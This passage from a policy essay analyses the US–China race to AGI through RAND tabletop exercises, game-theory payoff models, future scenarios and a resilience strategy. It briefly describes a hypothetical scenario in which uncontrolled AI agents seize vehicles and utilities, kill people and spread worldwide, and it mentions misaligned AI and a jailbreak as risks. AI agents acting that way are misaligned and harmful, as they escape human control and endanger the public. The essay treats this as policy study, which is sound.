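| Falling behind China is more dangerous than AI itself | Slow China down or speed America up |
| Unsafe AI is the greater danger | Give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China |

Participants could not check these beliefs during the exercise. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. They also had to decide whether China could meet its 12-month deadline and whether the American company really had AGI. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for public money.

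Officials faced a smaller version of this problem with the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026. A government that already tests frontier models and receives incident reports can better judge such claims. Testing and disclosure rules are therefore useful even to people who want to race to AGI, because the rules show how close American companies are to it.

The Chinese programme in the scenario is much larger than anything Beijing is known to have started. Its budget is more than 20 times the 60 billion yuan national AI fund, and it would probably run short of chips before money.

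### What the exercises can and cannot show

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each exercise lasts two hours, so the average group had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness".

The series includes scenarios called Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants have to respond before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

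Participants who suspected China of the attack considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so an official who assumes that every AI crisis is part of a race with China could drive away the partner the country would need most against a rogue AI.

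The exercises are useful for showing which facts would change a decision and what information or plans officials would want. In both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, participants wanted technical expertise that is now mostly in private companies.

The exercises are much weaker evidence about what a government would do. RAND does not choose participants at random or require them to prepare. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the other 33. The staff options may also steer the discussion, since a group is less likely to recommend something it has not been shown.

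Participants play only the American side, which is the exercise's most important limitation for judging a race. RAND writes both turns of the scenario in advance, so a group can recommend sabotaging a Chinese data centre without finding out whether China would retaliate. The exercise can show why an adviser might favour a crash programme, but not whether the programme would make the country safer.

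RAND has also tested what happens when a government loses its influence over AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals used a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safety limits, and the cabinet could not control it as it had FlowGPT. Rules that bind only domestic developers similarly leave a government without control over models built abroad.

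### A two-country game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice that two countries make at the same time. Each decides whether to develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated speed, and accelerating means giving less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first.

The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A. The second receives B, because it can still adopt AGI later. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added danger of misuse, uncontrolled AI or war between great powers.

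If the rival stays at the baseline speed, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also loses c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating brings the same gain with no additional loss.

This gives two possible games:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither accelerated.
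- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, each country prefers the baseline speed as long as the other chooses it too. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating while the rival holds back is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 before subtracting the loss from the added danger. The table shows the payoffs when that loss is 5 and when it is 20.

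| Choices | Payoffs if c = 5 | Payoffs if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

With a cost of 5, a country can raise its payoff from 70 to 77 by breaking an agreement to hold back. Its rival has the same incentive, so both accelerate and end up with 65 each. With a cost of 20, breaking the agreement would lower the country's payoff from 70 to 62. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate too, because it would get 50 instead of the 38 it would get by holding back.

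Trust is therefore essential even when both countries consider a race too dangerous. In the second case, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance (12/20) that its rival will too. Inspections that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would change its best choice from accelerating to holding back. In the first case, no amount of trust would be enough, because accelerating is the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back.

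Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments. They also argue that the two governments need a shared understanding of the risks. If only one of them believes that haste is dangerous, the other still has a reason to speed up.

The same formula can also cover domestic safety rules. A rule that causes little delay leaves the country that follows it with a chance close to 50%. In the example with a cost of 5, if x rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 3, which is below the cost, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. This assumes that dropping the light rule would be just as dangerous as dropping the heavier one, which is plausible for a security rule that prevents theft with little delay, but less so for a rule that mainly requires paperwork.

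### When AGI takes longer to arrive

Countries can change how fast they develop AI before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress and choose again. Each country gets C in such a round if both hold back and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F.

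Suppose both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". Restraint then lasts if

pC/(1 − p) + c > pD/(1 − p) + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side contains the benefits of continued cooperation and the danger it avoids, while the right side contains the benefits of a race and the temporary gain from starting one.

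This example keeps c at 5 from the earlier one and sets C to 2, D to 1 and F to 3. If p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average. Holding back is then worth 88 to each country and breaking the agreement 77, so restraint lasts. If p is 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average. Holding back is then worth 72 and breaking the agreement 73, so restraint fails.

A belief that AGI is close can therefore start a race that two countries would otherwise have avoided. Two Moonshots puts participants in this position by giving China a 12-month deadline. At a January 2026 panel summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants noted that experts' AGI timelines had shortened. By the logic of the game, that trend makes cooperation harder as well as more urgent.

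Punishment also works only if a country can detect that its rival has accelerated. A government might notice large new data centres but miss a decision to shift researchers away from safety work.

### What the model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments choose the pace of AI development and that companies follow. The American government does not have that control, since private companies decide how fast to train their models. A single national project would give it much more control, which would make it easier for Washington either to keep an agreement with China to slow down or to break one.

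The model also assumes that the two countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' panel warned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race. If Chan is right that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI, China may see less value in being first.

A race can still start in that case. Suppose the United States values first place at 60 more than second, as in the example, but China values it at only 20 more. Accelerating alone is then worth 12 to the United States and 4 to China, compared with a c of 5. China would hold back if the United States did, but the United States accelerates. China then accelerates too, because the danger already exists and accelerating improves its chance of being first. Both countries end up worse off than if neither had accelerated.

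The result depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. Suppose the first country to accelerate still lowers both countries' payoffs by 20, but the second lowers them by another 15. A country whose rival accelerated would then get 38 by holding back and 35 by accelerating too. Holding back would be its best choice whatever the rival did. The case for answering a Chinese crash programme with an American one therefore requires showing that the American programme would not add too much danger.

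Being second may also be better than the example suggests. A country that can copy the leader's methods or learn from its mistakes loses less by waiting, and if B is at least as large as A, that country has no reason to race. Distillation has already helped Chinese developers follow American ones closely, but AGI might be harder to copy if its owner kept it secret.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as choosing whether to cooperate or sabotage each other, rather than how fast to develop AI. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, so both choose it. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the competition more unstable.

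Repetition can therefore support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' game, but it makes matters worse in Root's. One plausible reason is that the threat of future punishment restrains a country only if its rival will still be able to punish it. A successful first strike, or a weapon the rival cannot defend against, could remove that ability. In both models, shared danger can lead to cooperation. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on non-proliferation.

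Both models turn beliefs about AGI into choices, much as the participants in Two Moonshots did, but the models make each assumption easier to see. A government cannot use either model to determine how large the danger is.

### Eight possible futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) examine centralisation more directly. They reviewed existing research, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They chose scenarios with large effects, including unlikely ones.

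| Result | One actor leads | Several actors race closely |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | The New '90s | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads |
| Its adversaries gain power | Authoritarian Advantage, with China dominant | Cold War 2 |
| Both lose power | The AGI Coup | The Wild Frontier |
| AGI development stops | Mushroom Cloud Computing, after a war | The Corked Bottle, after a treaty |

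In the most favourable future with several developers, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies benefit most because they adopt it quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips. Widespread use also gives ordinary organisations better tools to defend themselves. In another future, called Cold War 2, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, so the United States loses its clear military and economic advantage. Both countries avoid cooperating on safety because neither wants to fall behind.

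In the Wild Frontier, AGI becomes cheap to build or its weights spread through theft or open release. Criminals, companies and political extremists gain abilities that only states once had, and governments struggle to respond to them all. In the Corked Bottle, a serious AI accident leads to a treaty under which inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China sign it but secretly continue some forbidden work because inspections are patchy. The treaty slows development without ending the rivalry, much as Abraham and colleagues' game would predict for an agreement that nobody can reliably verify.

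Each column of Pavel and colleagues' table contains all four results, so the number of developers affects how the United States could win or lose but does not determine which happens. This supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that the degree of centralisation is a crucial determinant of who gains. With one leader, much depends on who that leader is and whether it can control its system. With several, more depends on the cost of AGI, the spread of model weights and cooperation among allies.

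Pavel and colleagues also point out that export controls can reduce the number of countries able to build AGI, while cheaper training can increase it whatever governments do. Centralisation therefore depends partly on policy and partly on how the technology develops.

The study describes centralisation across the world, whereas most American proposals concern centralisation within one country. If China remained three to eight months behind, merging every American laboratory would still leave the world with two close competitors, and the closest match in the table would be Cold War 2, not the New '90s. The merger would need to lengthen the American lead considerably for the New '90s to be the closer match.

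Most of the people Pavel and colleagues interviewed were AI experts, so the scenarios may give too much weight to technology and too little to politics. The interviewees were reluctant to describe the results as a simple American victory or defeat.

### What being first is worth

The strongest reason to race is that a small lead might grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that this could happen once AI automates AI research, because each improvement would help produce the next. A country with a large enough lead could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and build a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

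If automation makes research ten times as fast and one country automates three months before its rival, that country makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in 30. When the rival automates too, it is still three months behind, but a three-month lead now means a gap between their systems ten times as large as before. A lead that seemed trivial at the old pace could therefore become important without getting longer.

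The leader would still have to turn better AI into power before its rival caught up. It might find software flaws within days, but new weapons require materials, factories and testing. If research became harder as the easy discoveries ran out, the leader would slow down first and the rival could close the gap. A decisive advantage would therefore require both a rapid acceleration in research and a quick way to use the results.

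In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing. They doubt that winning would let a country completely dominate the losers. They also argue that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leave safety research less able to reduce it. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, they think A − B is smaller and c is larger than supporters of racing believe.

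Their alternative is international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, which they think could provide most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. This is the hardest part of their case to establish. Cooperation requires a willing rival and a way to check compliance, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that China offers neither. But a country does not need to trust its rival fully to avoid a crash programme, because if haste is dangerous enough, the programme may be a mistake even when the rival has one.

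*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* is a 2025 collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The contributors disagree about whether the main threat is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI. Sarah Kreps takes the second view and argues that faster development could steady relations between rivals. If governments are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows how close AGI is, shortening that period leaves less time for a fatal mistake.

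Racing to shorten the uncertain period reduces the total risk of war only if it does not raise the monthly risk too much. Suppose the period would otherwise last 24 months, with a 1% chance of war each month, for a total risk of about 21%. If racing cut the period to 12 months but raised the monthly risk to 1.5%, the total would fall to about 17%. If it raised the monthly risk to 3%, the total would be about 31%.

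Uncertainty might persist even after AGI arrives. In Two Moonshots, officials had another disputed claim to assess when a company announced that it had reached AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' panel thought that definitions based on benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. It preferred to ask what a system can do, such as automate much of research and development or work independently for long periods. But a rival might still disagree about whether a system had these capabilities, or fear that its owner was hiding a better one.

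Other contributors to the collection doubt that traditional arms control would suit AGI. One proposal is an "AI cartel" that would help separate military uses of AI from civilian ones, which is difficult because a general-purpose model can serve both.

### The Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for AGI without first determining who will achieve it. They consider an all-out race a serious danger to the United States when it is driven by the belief that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win that race or slow AI down.

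The strategy's two main parts would both reduce what a rival could gain by attacking. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not easily disrupt its progress, and it would develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled military forces.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The missile submarine was one such development. A country that knew its submarines would survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first in a crisis, and its enemy had less to gain by attacking. Several protected sites and a stock of spare equipment could serve a similar purpose for data centres. These measures would address the cheap attacks that worried Harris and Harris.

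The two-country game shows that resilience can make a country safer even if it fails to stop the race. In the earlier example, A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 5. Suppose better defences raised America's payoff for coming second from 40 to 80. If China held back, the United States would no longer want to accelerate. But China's payoffs would not have changed, so China would still accelerate and the United States would follow. America's expected payoff would still rise from 65 to 85, because losing the race would hurt it much less.

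The RAND article *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars when they feared subjugation. It favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of sabotage, which *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on more heavily. Resilience gives a country less reason to attack before its rival succeeds, because the country could survive that success.

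Resilience would offer much less protection if the first country to automate AI research could improve its weapons faster than anyone could build defences. Resilience would also take time and money, which a government that expected AGI within a year might spend on its own crash programme instead. Jackson expects AGI's effects to arrive over several years, which would make resilience more attractive because defenders could keep adapting.

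Rideout is compatible with rules on AI companies, especially security standards and requirements for backup systems. It fits less well with a single project at one main site, because losing that site could halt American progress. Protected data centres would also not stop an American company from building a system it could not control, so a government worried that domestic development was moving too fast would still need safety rules, an agreement with its rivals, or both.
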